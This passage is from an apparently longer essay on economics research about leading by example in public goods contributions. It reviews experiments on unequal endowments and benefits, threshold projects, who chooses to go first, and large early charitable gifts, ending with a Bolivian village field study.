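If they choose their hours at the same time, one equilibrium is for both to dig for 5 hours and end up £37.50 better off. Neither wants to dig longer, because an extra hour would be worth less than the tiredness and discomfort it caused.

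Now suppose one of them digs first. For every extra hour she works, the other adds half an hour to narrow the gap. The leader therefore digs for 7 hours and the follower for 6. The leader ends up £40 better off and the follower £46.50, so both gain from the change, and the follower again gains more.

This follower works longer because she finds it unpleasant to do visibly less than her neighbour, not because she has learned something about the ditch or wants to repay a kindness. She would respond in the same way if the leader had dug for longer by accident.

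In linear games with equal members, a follower who wants to match the leader's contribution behaves the same way as one who dislikes unequal earnings. When everyone has the same endowment and the same return, a member who gives 5 tokens less than the leader also earns exactly 5 tokens more, so matching the leader's contribution also equalizes their earnings. The two motives lead to different behavior when endowments or returns differ, because matching the leader's contribution may leave their earnings far apart.

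## Do others give more when the first mover is richer?

The evidence so far gives little reason to think that followers give more because their leader is rich. In linear public goods games, a leader's example seems to work less well in unequal groups than in equal ones. A rich first mover can do more for a threshold public good, where her gift shows the others which project to support.

### Three ways to read the same gift

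Suppose the owner of the large house writes £300 on the sheet. This is a lot of money to the nurse, but she knows the owner will hardly miss it. She could think the gift generous because the amount is large, or stingy because it is a small share of the owner's wealth, and what she thinks she owes in return depends on which comparison she makes.

In the linear game, a follower's contribution can vary widely depending on how she compares herself with the leader. Suppose she has 20 tokens, the leader gives 10, and everyone gets the same return from the group account. She might give the same amount as the leader or the same share of her endowment. She might also want them both to earn the same, which means keeping as many tokens as the leader keeps. The table shows what she gives under each rule.

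| Leader's endowment | Leader gives | To match the amount | To match the share | To earn the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

When the leader has 40 tokens and gives 10, the follower may give 10, 5 or nothing, depending on which rule she uses. Under the last rule, the follower gives nothing because the leader still has 30 tokens, more than the follower started with.

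A leader with 40 tokens who wants this follower to give 10 must therefore give 10, 20 or 30 herself, depending on the follower's idea of fairness. She has enough tokens to give any of these amounts, so being rich doesn't prevent her from setting a good example. But under two of the three fairness rules, she must give more than a leader with 20 tokens would need to. Under the same two rules, a poor leader who gives 10 tokens sets an especially strong example.

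A follower who doesn't know the leader's endowment can confidently match only the amount the leader gave, not the share. She can also assume, in her own favour, that the leader is rich and has given a small share, and a poor leader who has given everything can't prove otherwise.

### Unequal endowments

Levati, Sutter and van der Heijden (2007), in *Leading by Example in a Public Goods Experiment with Heterogeneity*, gave group members different endowments and had one member lead by contributing first. Having a leader raised average contributions, but by less than in groups with equal endowments. When members did not know how the endowments were distributed, having a leader made almost no difference.

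We should expect this if followers judge a gift by the giver's means. It doesn't prove that they do, because hiding the endowments may also have affected the leaders. A rich leader who knows that nobody can see her wealth can give little without looking stingy, and followers may have copied these small gifts.

Levati and colleagues also gave some leaders the power to exclude group members, but contributions did not rise significantly. This may be because members of unequal groups disagree about how much each of them should give, and the power to exclude doesn't resolve that disagreement.

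The members of these groups took turns leading, so the leader was sometimes rich and sometimes poor. The average gain from having a leader therefore can't show whether followers copied rich or poor leaders more. Neitzel and Sääksvuori (2013) kept the same leader throughout and found no gain from leadership in groups with unequal endowments. This is surprising because Eichenseer found that leading usually works less well when the role rotates often. Perhaps taking turns seems fairer when members start with different amounts, but two experiments are too few to tell.

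### Unequal benefits

Members can also disagree about fair shares because they get different returns from the public good. In Yu and Kocher's groups, two members had a return of 0.4 and two had a return of 0.8. If both high-benefit members give all 20 of their tokens, the low-benefit members need to give only about 2 each for all four to earn the same. But a member who thinks everyone should give the same amount would expect the low-benefit members to give 20 each.

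The experiment had 236 participants in Munich, who stayed in the same groups for ten rounds. In some groups, the computer picked one of the two high-benefit members to lead each round, and in others it picked one of the two low-benefit members. Members gave an average of 7.2 tokens without a leader, 8.2 with a low-benefit leader, 9.2 with a high-benefit leader, and 8.4 when members could volunteer to lead. The differences from the leaderless groups were not statistically significant, but contributions fell more slowly over the rounds when the computer appointed a leader.

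Yu and Kocher concluded that leading has only a small effect when benefits are unequal, but a high-benefit leader raised contributions by about 2 tokens out of 20, or 10 percentage points, nearly as much as Eisenkopf and Kölpin found across many experiments. Yu and Kocher had only 11 or 12 groups in each version without volunteers, and calculated that they would have needed 63 in each to detect a difference of this size reliably. The experiment therefore leaves open how much, if at all, unequal benefits weaken the effect of leading.

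When the leader was a high-benefit member, the other high-benefit member gave 13% less than she did, and the low-benefit members gave 55% less. The low-benefit members behaved as though everyone should earn the same, and so those who gained more should contribute more.

When a low-benefit member led, the high-benefit followers gave only slightly more than she did. In groups without a leader, high-benefit members gave about two and a half times as much as low-benefit members. A low-benefit leader seems to have given the high-benefit followers a reason to think everyone should give the same amount.

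Each type of follower thus favoured the idea of fairness that let them give less. If people do the same with wealth, poor followers of a rich leader will look at what she has left, and rich followers of a poor leader will look at the amount she gave. Followers in an unequal group would then have a reason to give less whoever led. Yu and Kocher did not vary wealth, so extending their result to it is a guess.

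A leader's benefit also affects whether she gains by giving more. For each extra token from a high-benefit leader, the other high-benefit member gave about 0.6 tokens more and each of the two low-benefit members gave about 0.15 more, or 0.9 in total. The leader lost 0.2 on her own token and gained 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 from the others' extra contributions. For each extra token from a low-benefit leader, each follower gave roughly 0.3 more. That leader lost 0.6 on her own token and gained about 0.35 from the others. These figures assume that the leader's contribution caused the whole response, but even then the low-benefit leader had a net loss.

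A leader with a lot to gain can keep setting a good example without losing by it, which is a practical argument for choosing her even if her followers respond no more strongly. In the experiment, appointed high-benefit leaders kept their contributions fairly steady over the ten rounds, while appointed low-benefit leaders reduced theirs.

### Gifts that cost the leader little

A leader may gain so much from the public good that giving is in her own interest whatever the others do. In the linear game, this happens when her return on each token she gives is above 1. With a return of 0.9 she loses 0.1 per token, and with a return of 1.1 she gains 0.1. This small difference determines whether she sacrifices anything for the group by giving.

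In *Leading with(out) Sacrifice?*, Glöckner, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2009) compared two settings in which one group member had a stronger incentive to contribute than the rest. The others were more inclined to cooperate when contributing was a sacrifice for that member than when it was her best choice anyway.

In Hermalin's model, a gift that costs the leader little is weaker evidence of the good's value. That explanation doesn't apply if everyone already knows the returns, as players of these games normally do. More likely, followers feel less need to repay a leader who was only looking after herself. In the linear game, a token costs a rich leader the same as anyone else, but followers may still feel that she has given up less.

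Paying someone to lead can also make others doubt her motives. In *Leadership and Incentives*, Cappelen, Reme and colleagues (2016) let group members volunteer to contribute first and varied how much the leader was paid for doing so. A moderate payment raised average contributions substantially, by 63% according to an earlier version of the paper, *Leadership and incentives* (2014).

Cappelen and colleagues found that a higher payment did harm in two ways. It attracted more free riders to the role, and it produced what they call "social crowding-out", in which the leader's example loses some of its influence because she has been well paid to set it. This effect is different from the crowding out in Varian's model. It also appeared in a separate survey of the general population.

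High pay therefore does damage by changing both who leads and how the others respond. Only the second effect might apply to a leader who was already rich, and even that comparison is loose because her money wasn't payment for leading. The leaders in this experiment are more like a well-paid chief executive who makes the first gift to a staff appeal than like the owner of the large house.

Au and Chung (2007), Collins (2016), and Dasgupta and Orman (2013) studied groups in which some members could contribute at lower cost or more productively than others, and found that contributions were higher when these members went first. A leader who finds it easy to give may give so much that her followers contribute more in total, even if they respond less to each token she gives. The same could be true of a rich leader, in which case the total effect of her wealth would depend on how much of it she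 gave.

### A project that needs the rich member

In most of these experiments, every token contributed benefited the group. With a threshold public good, the group benefits only if contributions reach a set total, so a rich member's contribution may decide whether the group gets anything. Results from one kind of game may therefore not hold in the other.

Corazzini and colleagues ran their 2025 threshold experiment with 360 participants in Venice, in fixed groups of one member with 76 tokens and three with 48. In each of 12 rounds, members could put tokens into any of 12 projects. A group could fund only one, because the threshold of 132 tokens was 60% of the group's total.

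Members earned 2 points for each token they kept. If a project reached 132 tokens, every member received a point for each token in it, plus a bonus. If it fell short, its tokens were lost. Without any cooperation, the rich member would end a round with 152 points and each of the others with 96.

The bonuses gave the rich member and the other three different favourite projects. The rich member's favourite paid her a bonus of 39 points and each of the others 27. A project that the other three preferred paid her 21 and each of them 33. Both kinds paid 120 points in total bonuses, so neither was better for the group as a whole. The remaining projects paid everyone 20.

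In half the groups, the three ordinary members shared a single favourite project. In the other half, they shared three favourites that were equally good for all of them. Corazzini and colleagues call the first kind of majority organized and the second unorganized. Members of an unorganized majority agreed on which projects were best but had no obvious way to settle on one of the three.

A group could fail because its members backed different projects or because they gave too few tokens to the same one. Once a project was close to the threshold, however, finishing it was in everyone's interest. If the others had put 100 tokens into the rich member's favourite project, she would give up 64 points by contributing the last 32 tokens and receive 171 points in return. She would still gain if the project needed all 76 of her tokens, because she would give up 152 points.

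### Going first, last or at the same time

The rich member contributed before the other three in some groups, after them in others, and at the same time in the rest. Fifteen groups played each of the six versions. The table shows how often the groups funded a project.

| Majority | Rich member goes | Any project funded | Her favourite funded | A majority favourite funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | At the same time | 48% | 34% | 14% |
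| Divided | First | 76% | 60% | 16% |
| Divided | Last | 63% | 38% | 25% |
| United | At the same time | 59% | 0% | 59% |
| United | First | 71% | 31% | 37% |
| United | Last | 79% | 19% | 61% |

Having the rich member go first helped most when the majority was divided, raising the success rate by 28 percentage points. She could solve the group's main problem by showing which project she supported. On average, she put 42 tokens into her own favourite and 12 into the majority's. For each extra token she put into her favourite, each of the other three put about 0.3 more into it and less into their own favourites.

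Followers tended to give less if the first mover's gift was very small, since the project then looked unlikely to succeed. They also gave less if it was very large, because the project needed less from them. Followers in a threshold game therefore still substitute the first mover's gift for their own, but mostly once success is within reach.

A united majority already knew which project to back, so it needed a leader less. The rich member seemed to recognize this. When she led such a group, she divided her tokens fairly evenly, giving 24 to her own favourite and 18 to the majority's. The success rate was 12 percentage points higher than when everyone chose at the same time, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

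Having the rich member go last helped a united majority more, by 21 points. The three ordinary members could put their tokens into one project and rely on the rich member to see how much was missing and contribute it. This was harder for a divided majority, which might spread its tokens over several projects and leave none close enough to finish.

The rich member also wasted less money when she went last. In rounds when a divided majority failed to fund anything, she lost about 34 tokens if she had gone first and 4 if she had gone last. The other three lost about 17 tokens each in both cases.

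Corazzini and colleagues advise that a rich or especially capable member should lead a divided group and go last in a united one. The results point in that direction: going first beat going last by 13 points with a divided majority, but did worse by 8 points with a united one. However, a rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that chance could explain either gap. There is stronger evidence that taking turns beats choosing at the same time.

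The benefit of going last probably does not extend to games without a threshold. Rivas and Sutter (2008) found that groups whose leader contributed last gave no more than groups without a leader. In these games, the last mover has no shortfall to cover, so the others can't count on her to reward their effort.

### Whose project the group chooses

A rich member can influence a group without going first. In *Coordinated selection of collective action*, Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues (2024) studied groups whose members differed in wealth and chose at the same time. The groups tended to settle on the richest member's preferred project, although it was no more efficient than the alternatives.

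The members could not lobby or talk to each other, and nobody had private information. Corazzini and colleagues explain the result by what members expected of one another. Each wanted to support the same project as the others, and the rich member's favourite stood out. A member who expected the others to choose it did best by choosing it too, even if she preferred another.

In the 2025 experiment, the majority easily overcame this bias when it had an alternative that stood out just as much. When everyone chose at the same time, groups with a united majority never funded the rich member's favourite. Groups with a divided majority funded it more often than the majority's favourites, but the difference was not statistically significant. Corazzini and colleagues suggest that the bias was weaker than in 2024 because the ordinary members shared the same favourites. In the earlier experiment, each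 preferred a different project.

The rich member regained some influence by going first. When she contributed before a united majority, her favourite won 31% of the time, almost as often as the majority's. Corazzini and colleagues conclude that a united majority gets its way no matter when the rich member contributes, but that is clearly true only when she goes last or at the same time as the others.

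When the majority was divided, a rich leader's early gift made success much more likely, but almost all the extra successes were for the project she preferred. The ordinary members still gained, because their bonus from her preferred project was only 6 points lower than from their own. They might have been less willing to follow if the difference had been larger.

### Who pays

The next table shows what members gave to projects that succeeded, with the share of their endowment in brackets. The earnings are averages over all rounds, including those in which the group failed.

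| Majority | Rich member goes | She gives | Each other member gives | She earns | Each other member earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | At the same time | 62 (82%) | 31 (65%) | 145 | 127 |
| Divided | First | 61 (80%) | 31 (64%) | 186 | 177 |
| Divided | Last | 61 (81%) | 27 (57%) | 181 | 154 |
| United | At the same time | 43 (57%) | 38 (79%) | 177 | 143 |
| United | First | 50 (66%) | 36 (76%) | 195 | 169 |
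| United | Last | 48 (63%) | 30 (62%) | 196 | 170 |

The other members did not give more to successful projects when the rich member went first. Their contributions were almost the same as when everyone chose at the same time. They earned more because their tokens went to a successful project more often.

Corazzini and colleagues describe the division of costs as progressive because the rich member always gave more tokens than anyone else. She gave a larger share of her tokens than the others did only when the majority was divided. When the majority was united and she went first or at the same time as the others, she gave a smaller share than they did. The difficulty of interpreting a leader's gift therefore also affects how we judge the results, since she was generous in all six versions by amount but in three by share.

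Some earlier threshold experiments suggest that the share of their endowment people give matters to the players too. Corazzini and colleagues cite Rapoport and Suleiman (1993) and Brekke and others (2017), who found that members with unequal endowments tended to give similar shares of what they had. Groups with unequal endowments were also less likely to fund the good than groups with equal ones.

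With a divided majority, the rich member gave about the same to a successful project whether she went first, last or at the same time as the others. A selfish majority that went first could have left her to give much more. If the other three had given 56 tokens in total, about 19 each, she would still have gained by giving all 76 of hers. Instead, they gave 27 to 30 each. This was less than the 38 each they gave when everyone chose at the same time, so they did take some advantage of going first, especially when they were united.

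When the rich member went last, groups also stopped closer to the 132-token threshold. With a united majority, successful groups contributed about 137 tokens when she went last and 159 when she went first. Each token above the threshold costs its giver a point but gains the group 2 points overall, as in a linear game. A successful round was therefore worth slightly less when she went last. This offset the higher success rate, so with a united majority, everyone earned almost exactly the same whether she went first or last.

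### Would a still richer leader do more?

The rich member of these groups always had more than the others, and the experiment varied when she could act, so it can't show whether an ordinary member would have led just as well. An ordinary member who gave first would also have singled out a project, though her gift would have paid for less of it.

The rules do suggest one way greater wealth would matter. In the example of the £900 pipe, the owner's £450 left a gap that either neighbour would have paid for alone. The rich member in Venice could not leave a gap that one follower could fill, because even if she gave all 76 tokens, 56 were still missing and each follower had only 48. A follower who expected nothing from the other two would therefore keep her tokens, and the project would fail.

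The leader could have left a gap of exactly 48 tokens by contributing all 84 of hers. Any follower would rather fill that gap alone than let the project fail, because she would give up 96 points and receive at least 159. The leader would give up 168 points. If the project was her favourite, she would receive 171, a gain of only 3. If it was the majority's favourite, she would receive 153 and do better to keep her tokens.

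More wealth than that would add little. A selfish member would give at most 85 tokens to her favourite project, however many she had, because the project brings her 171 points and each token she keeps is worth 2. She would therefore never contribute all 132 tokens herself. Corazzini and colleagues also warn that members may become less willing to share costs fairly when the differences between them are more extreme.

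## Who goes first when members can choose?

In most experiments so far, the experimenter decided who contributed first. Outside the laboratory, members often decide this themselves, and anyone who expects to do badly by leading can wait. In Varian's model, total contributions fall only when the keener member goes first and gives little. When people can choose the order, they seem to avoid this sequence, and informed members usually agree to lead. There is much less evidence on whether volunteers lead better than appointed leaders.

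### Bidding for the first move

Varian imagined an auction in which the two members bid for the right to go first. In the earlier example, the nurse and the owner of the large house have standalone contributions of £2,000 and £1,000 respectively. If the nurse goes first, she gives nothing and ends up about £614 better off than if the owner goes first and leaves her to pay £2,000, so she would bid up to that amount.

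The owner would bid much more. If she goes first, she gets a £2,000 repair for nothing. If the nurse goes first, the owner pays £1,000 for a smaller repair. The difference is worth about £1,693 to her, so she wins the auction. The nurse then pays the full £2,000 for the repair, the same total as with sealed envelopes.

The owner cares less about the lane than the nurse does, but will pay more to go first. Each household is bidding for the chance to free ride on the other, and the nurse is the better one to free ride on because she will buy the bigger repair. The owner's bid is £1,079 higher, which is exactly how much better off the two households are together with the bigger repair. Varian proved that the less keen member always bids more, provided that the keener one would free ride if she led. If the nurse were so keen that she would pay for everything whoever went first, neither household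 would bid anything.

The result also depends on a pound being worth the same to both households. If the less keen household were poor, it might not be able to afford the winning bid.

Sometimes nobody chooses the order, as in parental care, one of Varian's examples. A male mammal contributes first, by fertilizing the eggs, and can then leave the female to raise the young. In some species of fish, the female lays her eggs before the male fertilizes them, so she can leave him to look after them.

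### Announcing a time or committing to an amount

Without an auction, both households might try to go first. Economists often study this with two games that Hamilton and Slutsky published in 1990. In "observable delay", members tell each other whether they will contribute early or late, then choose their amounts. In "action commitment", a member can go early only by contributing an amount, without knowing whether the other will also go early.

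Suppose the nurse and the owner play the first game. The owner can safely announce that she will contribute early. If the nurse announces the same, they contribute simultaneously. If the nurse announces that she will wait, the owner gives nothing. In both cases the nurse pays £2,000. The owner could lose only by waiting, because the nurse might then go first and leave the owner to pay. So the owner goes early, and the total contribution is £2,000.

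In the second game, the owner is better off waiting. If the nurse has already given something, the owner can adjust her gift to it. If the nurse waits too, they contribute simultaneously and the nurse pays. But a nurse who expects the owner to wait will commit to giving nothing. The owner then pays £1,000, and the total is half what it was in the first game. The owner could try to prevent this by committing to give nothing herself, but if both households did that at once, there would be no repair.

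Nosenzo and Sefton (2009), in *Endogenous Move Structure and Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, found the same contrast in Varian's model. The model predicts a favourable order of moves under observable delay but a harmful one under action commitment, so a small change in the rules is enough to reverse the prediction.

The rules mattered much less in the laboratory, where Nosenzo and Sefton (2010) report that players behaved similarly in both games. They avoided the order in which the keener member commits to a low contribution, and tended to delay instead.

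A dislike of unequal earnings could explain the delay, and Nosenzo and Sefton show that this dislike changes the order of moves the theory predicts. The nurse's plan to give nothing works only if the owner then pays close to the full £1,000. If the owner gives less than about £736, the nurse would have been better off waiting and paying £2,000 herself. She has good reason to worry, because Gächter and colleagues found that followers often punish a low first gift by giving less themselves.

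Nosenzo and Sefton conclude that the opportunity to commit may reduce contributions less than economists had thought. Waiting does reduce giving in groups where a generous example would have persuaded others to give more. In Varian's model, though, a generous example would not have this effect, and if both members wait, they give as much as they would if they had to contribute at the same time.

### When incomes differ

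The nurse and the owner in the auction differ only in how much they want the repair. *Endogenous Timing and Income Inequality in the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (Itaya, Mizushima and Kurosaka, 2018) examines how differences in income affect the order of contributions. In its game, two members each announce "lead" or "follow". If their choices differ, the one who chose "lead" contributes first. Otherwise, they contribute simultaneously.

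The earlier example in which the owner has 14, the nurse has 10 and each household's utility is *x* × *G* shows what happens when incomes are fairly close.

| Owner announces | Nurse announces | Total given | Owner's utility | Nurse's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | Lead | 8 | 64 | 64 |
| Lead | Follow | 6 | 72 | 36 |
| Follow | Lead | 7 | 49 | 70 |
| Follow | Follow | 8 | 64 | 64 |

The owner and the nurse each do better by announcing that they will lead, whatever the other announces. Each hopes to exploit the other by leading, but since both announce it, they contribute simultaneously and give 8 in total, more than if either had led alone.

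If the owner has 18 and the nurse has 6, neither cares who leads, because the owner gives 9 and the nurse gives nothing in either order, whatever they announce.

Between these cases, only the poorer household has a reason to insist on leading. Suppose the owner has 16.5 and the nurse has 7.5. If the nurse leads, she gives nothing and the owner gives 8.25. If the owner leads, she gives only 4.5 and the nurse adds 1.5. The nurse's utility is about 62 in the first case and 36 in the second, so she announces that she will lead, mainly to stop the owner from leading. After that, the owner's announcement has no effect.

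In this theory, a rich member never leads a poorer one when that would lower the total. Basso, Jara-Moroni and Zúñiga-Leyton (2025), in *The Role of Endogenous Timing in Public Goods Provision*, reach a similar conclusion for pairs, whether or not the two members value the good equally. Under observable delay, both members want to avoid following a free rider, so they contribute simultaneously, which gives a higher total than taking turns.

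Itaya and colleagues tested their predictions with 110 students at Hokkaido University. In each of ten rounds, the computer divided ten tokens at random between two students who had not met before in the experiment. They announced their roles and then contributed.

When neither student in a pair had an income above six of the ten tokens, both should have announced "lead" every time. Only 20% of these pairs did so, compared with 29% of pairs with less equal incomes. Students with more tokens were generally more likely to choose to follow, although those with nine tended to lead.

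The predictions about contributions were more accurate. Individual contributions were close to the predicted amounts for almost every division of the tokens, and pairs gave slightly less when they took turns (3.31 tokens) than when they contributed simultaneously (3.47). This comparison is a weak test of whether taking turns lowers contributions, because it combines equal and unequal pairs. The students also chose the order themselves, so those who took turns may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

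Itaya and colleagues thought that fear of a mismatch might explain some of the announcements. Like other experimenters, they found signs that women were less likely to choose to lead. They also found signs that students who led in one round tended to lead again in the next, so some students may have been following a habit instead of working out which role was better.

Practice seems to matter a good deal. The 2018 paper concluded that the experiment did not support the timing predictions, but the published version reports that it supported most of them when participants had enough time to learn the consequences of their choices. Members who face such a choice only once, like most households with a failing pipe, may therefore behave more like the inexperienced students. According to the published version, a richer member may prefer to follow even if she doesn't care about fairness and has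 no doubts about the good's quality.

### Voting for an informed leader

The choice is easier when a leader's contribution tells the other member something useful, because both can then gain from contributing in sequence. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2005), in *After you*, let pairs of students vote on the order in the game with returns of 0, 30 or 60 pence. One player in each pair would learn the return before contributing. Before she learned it, both players voted on whether the other player would see her decision before contributing. They contributed in sequence only if both voted for it.

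Pairs chose to take turns in 81% of 432 votes, and the share hardly changed over the 18 rounds. Both players earned more when they took turns, with informed players averaging 67 pence a round compared with 53 otherwise, and uninformed players averaging 71 pence compared with 54.

The uninformed players voted to see the informed player's decision 99% of the time. The informed players agreed to reveal it 82% of the time, so they were responsible for nearly all the failed votes. Potters and colleagues suggest that people are used to situations in which they benefit from hiding their own actions and watching those of others. Being asked whether to let someone see your choice may make you wary of doing so.

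Some informed players may also have voted against leading because they happened to have followers who copied them less often. Potters and colleagues compared the 13 informed players who always voted to lead in the second half of the experiment with the 11 who voted against it at least once. In the first half, followers had copied 87% of the contributions made by the players who later always voted to lead, and 79% of those made by the other 11. Leading was still more profitable for both groups, and even the 11 voted against it in only about three of the last nine rounds.

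Players contributed less often after a failed vote than when the experimenters made them choose simultaneously. At a return of 60 pence, where contributing is in a player's own interest, informed players contributed 69% of the time after a failed vote, compared with 98% when they had no vote. Uninformed players contributed 22% of the time, compared with 33%. They may have felt less generous towards a partner who had just refused to lead, although the players who refused may also have been less cooperative to begin with.

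Pairs that voted to take turns gave slightly more than pairs that the experimenters made take turns, but the difference could easily be chance. Overall, imposing the order led to higher contributions than allowing a vote, because some pairs that could vote failed to adopt it. Potters and colleagues therefore suggest that a fundraiser who wants to maximize contributions should ask the informed donors first and announce what they give.

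A major reason for the high level of agreement is probably that, in the game with returns of 0, 30 or 60 pence, each player should earn the same whether she leads or follows. Potters and colleagues contrast this game with a 2002 experiment by Huck and others on two competing firms, in which the firm that moves first earns more than the one that follows. There, both players usually chose to move early, so neither led.

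### Who pays for a convincing gift?

In that experiment, the leader learned the return for free and could persuade the follower with an ordinary contribution. A donor who wants to persuade others that a new building is worth paying for may have to inspect the plans and then give far more than she otherwise would. Each donor would like someone to do this but would prefer that another donor did it.

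Andreoni (2006), in *Leadership Giving in Charitable Fund-Raising*, used this problem to explain why campaigns often start with a very large gift from one rich donor. One fundraising handbook he quotes recommends a lead gift of at least 10% of the campaign's goal.

In his model, a project can be worthless, fairly good or excellent, and anyone can pay to find out which. A donor who learns that it is worthless gives nothing, and the others believe her. If it is worth building, though, she has the same reason to exaggerate as Hermalin's leader, so the others won't accept an ordinary gift as proof of excellence. To convince them, she has to give more than she would be willing to give if the project were only fairly good.

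The donors are then in what economists call a war of attrition, where each waits for another to give in. Suppose repairing the lane's pipe would benefit each household by £100 a year for ten years, but one household must first bear the whole burden of proving that the repair is worthwhile. Because the owner is rich, this burden would feel to her like losing £300. It would feel like losing £600 to the nurse and £800 to the engineer.

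After seven years, acting would no longer be worthwhile for anyone. Between years four and seven, only the owner would still be willing to act, so she would gain nothing by waiting and would act at year four. The nurse can work this out in advance. If she acted today, she would get the repair at most four years sooner, which is worth at most £400 to her, and she would pay £600. She therefore never acts, and neither does the engineer. The owner knows this too, so she acts immediately.

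Andreoni uses the same reasoning to show that the richest donor leads without delay, provided the cost of finding out is small compared with her income. An extra pound is worth less to her than to the others, so she would be the last one still willing to give as time runs out.

To convince the others in this model, a leader must give all her wealth above a certain level, which is the same whoever leads. A leader with £1,000 more than another possible leader must therefore give £1,000 more to be equally persuasive. Wealth determines who leads, but for a given amount of wealth in the group, the total raised is the same whether the richest donor or a slightly poorer one leads.

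Who goes first can depend on knowledge as well as wealth. On the lane, the retired engineer already knows the state of the pipe, while the owner would have to pay for a survey. If everyone knows what each person would have to spend to get this information, the leader is the person with the best combination of low costs and high income. Andreoni thinks these often go together, because rich people tend to be well educated or to know experts who can advise them.

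If people know only their own costs, they may all wait, each hoping that somebody else can inspect at lower cost. Each month in which nobody acts is further evidence that the others' costs are high, and eventually the person with the most to gain relative to her cost stops waiting. Andreoni expects this waiting mainly among the richest few. A fundraiser could shorten it by bringing them together to share the cost of an inspection, which might explain why several large donors often announce their gifts as a group.

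Andreoni did not test this theory of why rich people would agree to lead. He acknowledges that his best evidence for the practice itself is how often handbooks recommend it. The model also has another possible outcome, in which the leader shows only that the project is worth building, not whether it is excellent. The richest person still goes first, but her gift is no longer unusually large. Andreoni argues that this outcome is less likely if the leader can give again later. Rich donors may also lead simply because fundraisers ask them first.

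### What moves volunteers

In Andreoni's model and the pipe example, the leader benefits from what she persuades others to give. Some people lead without this reward. In *Altruistic or Expected Leadership?*, Fernández-Duque and Hiscox (2022) studied whether these people lead to help the cause or because they think others expect it of them.

In one experiment, first movers divided money between themselves and a charity, and each was matched with one follower who would face the same choice. Each first mover chose two amounts to give, one that the follower would see before deciding what to give and one that the follower would see only afterwards. Since the follower saw the gift in both cases, a first mover who gave more in the first case was probably not just trying to look generous.

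The first movers then chose which of the two cases would happen with a probability of two thirds. Someone who had given extra only out of obligation could use this choice to lower her chance of having to pay. The researchers also asked first movers how much they expected the follower to give in each case, because a generous person might want to hide her gift if she thought it would make the follower give less.

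A sizable minority gave more when they could influence the follower. First movers, whether or not they gave more, tended to want the follower to see their gift before he decided only if they thought it would increase what he gave. Fernández-Duque and Hiscox conclude that concern for the cause was the main motive, although they found some sign that expectations mattered too. Such people would volunteer to lead when they expected others to copy them and decline when they expected their gift to reduce what others gave.

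Other researchers have tried to infer leaders' motives by comparing what the same people give when they lead and when they follow. Fernández-Duque and Hiscox point out that this method is flawed because a follower's gift may also reflect what her leader gave. Their own design avoids this problem, but their first movers could not gain personally from the follower's gift. Leaders in most public goods games can, so someone who volunteers to lead those games may be generous, hoping to profit, or both.

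Volunteers' motives also depend on the terms of the role. Cappelen and colleagues found that high pay attracted more free riders to the role. In Varian's game, members who plan to give little have the most to gain by going first.

A group that relies on volunteers may therefore get a better or a worse leader than one chosen at random. The clearest comparison so far comes from Yu and Kocher's experiment on groups with unequal benefits. Groups that could choose volunteers gave slightly more than those with an appointed low-benefit leader and slightly less than those with an appointed high-benefit leader. These differences are small for an experiment of that size, so the results give no good reason to prefer either volunteers or appointed leaders.

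## Do large early gifts raise other people's giving?

In field experiments, large early gifts usually raise other people's giving. People have given more after an elected leader gave generously in public, or after a charity announced a large gift it had already received. But sometimes only the average gift or only the number of givers rose. Depending on how the charity uses it, an early gift can also displace some of what others would have given.

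### Elected leaders in Bolivia

In *Leadership and the voluntary provision of public goods*, Jack and Recalde (2015) ran an experiment in 52 rural Bolivian communities averaging about 27 households. Every community elects a president, whom Jack and Recalde call the "authority". The job is unpaid, and few people seem to seek it.

At a meeting in each community, 9 to 12 people each earned 45 bolivianos, about a day's farm wage, mostly for answering a survey. They could then give as much as they liked towards buying the local school environmental books, which cost 10 bolivianos each. The researchers split each meeting into two groups and used a different one of three procedures in each: everyone gave privately, a randomly chosen member announced a gift first, or the authority announced one first. The followers gave behind a cardboard screen, so nobody could punish them for giving little.

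| Who gives first | Leader's average gift (bolivianos) | Average gift of the others (bolivianos) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 7.8 |
| A random member | 10.6 | 7.4 |
| The authority | 14.3 | 7.8 |

After adjusting for differences between the groups, Jack and Recalde estimate that having the authority lead raised the total by about 20%, or roughly one extra book. This result is only marginally significant. Randomly chosen leaders did not raise the total.

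These authorities gave more when they went first, the opposite of what Varian's model predicts. Their own gifts accounted for nearly all of the increase in the total, since their followers gave the same on average as people in groups without a leader.

The authorities who led may have given more because others were watching, whether to set a good example or simply to look generous. Authorities who gave privately gave about as much as anyone else, but there were only eight of them, and the difference between authorities' public and private gifts was at best marginally significant.

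Followers' average giving did not change because two opposite responses offset each other. In groups without a leader, 38% of people gave at least 10 bolivianos, enough for a book. When an authority gave at least 10, followers were 15 percentage points more likely to do the same than people without a leader. When an authority gave less than 10, followers were 18 points less likely to give at least 10, so a prominent leader who gives little can reduce other people's giving.

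Followers also responded to randomly chosen leaders, but less clearly, and the difference between the two kinds of leader could be due to chance. The leaders chose their own gifts, so generous leaders may have happened to have generous followers. Jack and Recalde reduced this problem by comparing groups from the same community.

### Did the authorities reveal the books' quality?

Half of the participants, always including the leader, had five minutes to look through the books before anyone gave. If followers took the leader's gift as evidence of the books' quality, those who had not seen the books should have responded to it more strongly than those who had.

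Large early gifts from authorities raised other people's giving. When an authority gave little, followers who had not seen the books were less likely to give at least 10 bolivianos than followers who had. But followers who had seen the books also tended to give more after a large gift from the authority, so Jack and Recalde conclude that information about quality was only part of the explanation. Reciprocity or the authority's social status may also have mattered.

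The test in Bolivian villages is weaker than the laboratory experiment by Potters and colleagues, in which informed followers knew exactly what the good was worth. A villager who had looked through the books might still have thought that the authority was a better judge of them. Also, nobody told the other villagers that the leader had seen the books. Both problems could have made information seem less important than it was.

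The result also changed between versions of the paper. In an earlier draft, *Local leadership and the voluntary provision of public goods* (2013), Jack and Recalde wrote that seeing the books made people respond less to random leaders but not to authorities. In the published version, the difference appears with authorities, and the responses to random leaders do not fit the theory. Many of the comparisons are imprecise, so this experiment is not strong evidence for or against Hermalin's account.

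Jack and Recalde also asked whether the authorities' influence came from their office or from their personal characteristics. Authorities differed from their neighbours in gender, education, wealth, meeting attendance, trust in outside organizations and the share who were teachers. The researchers used these six traits to score how closely each leader resembled a typical authority.

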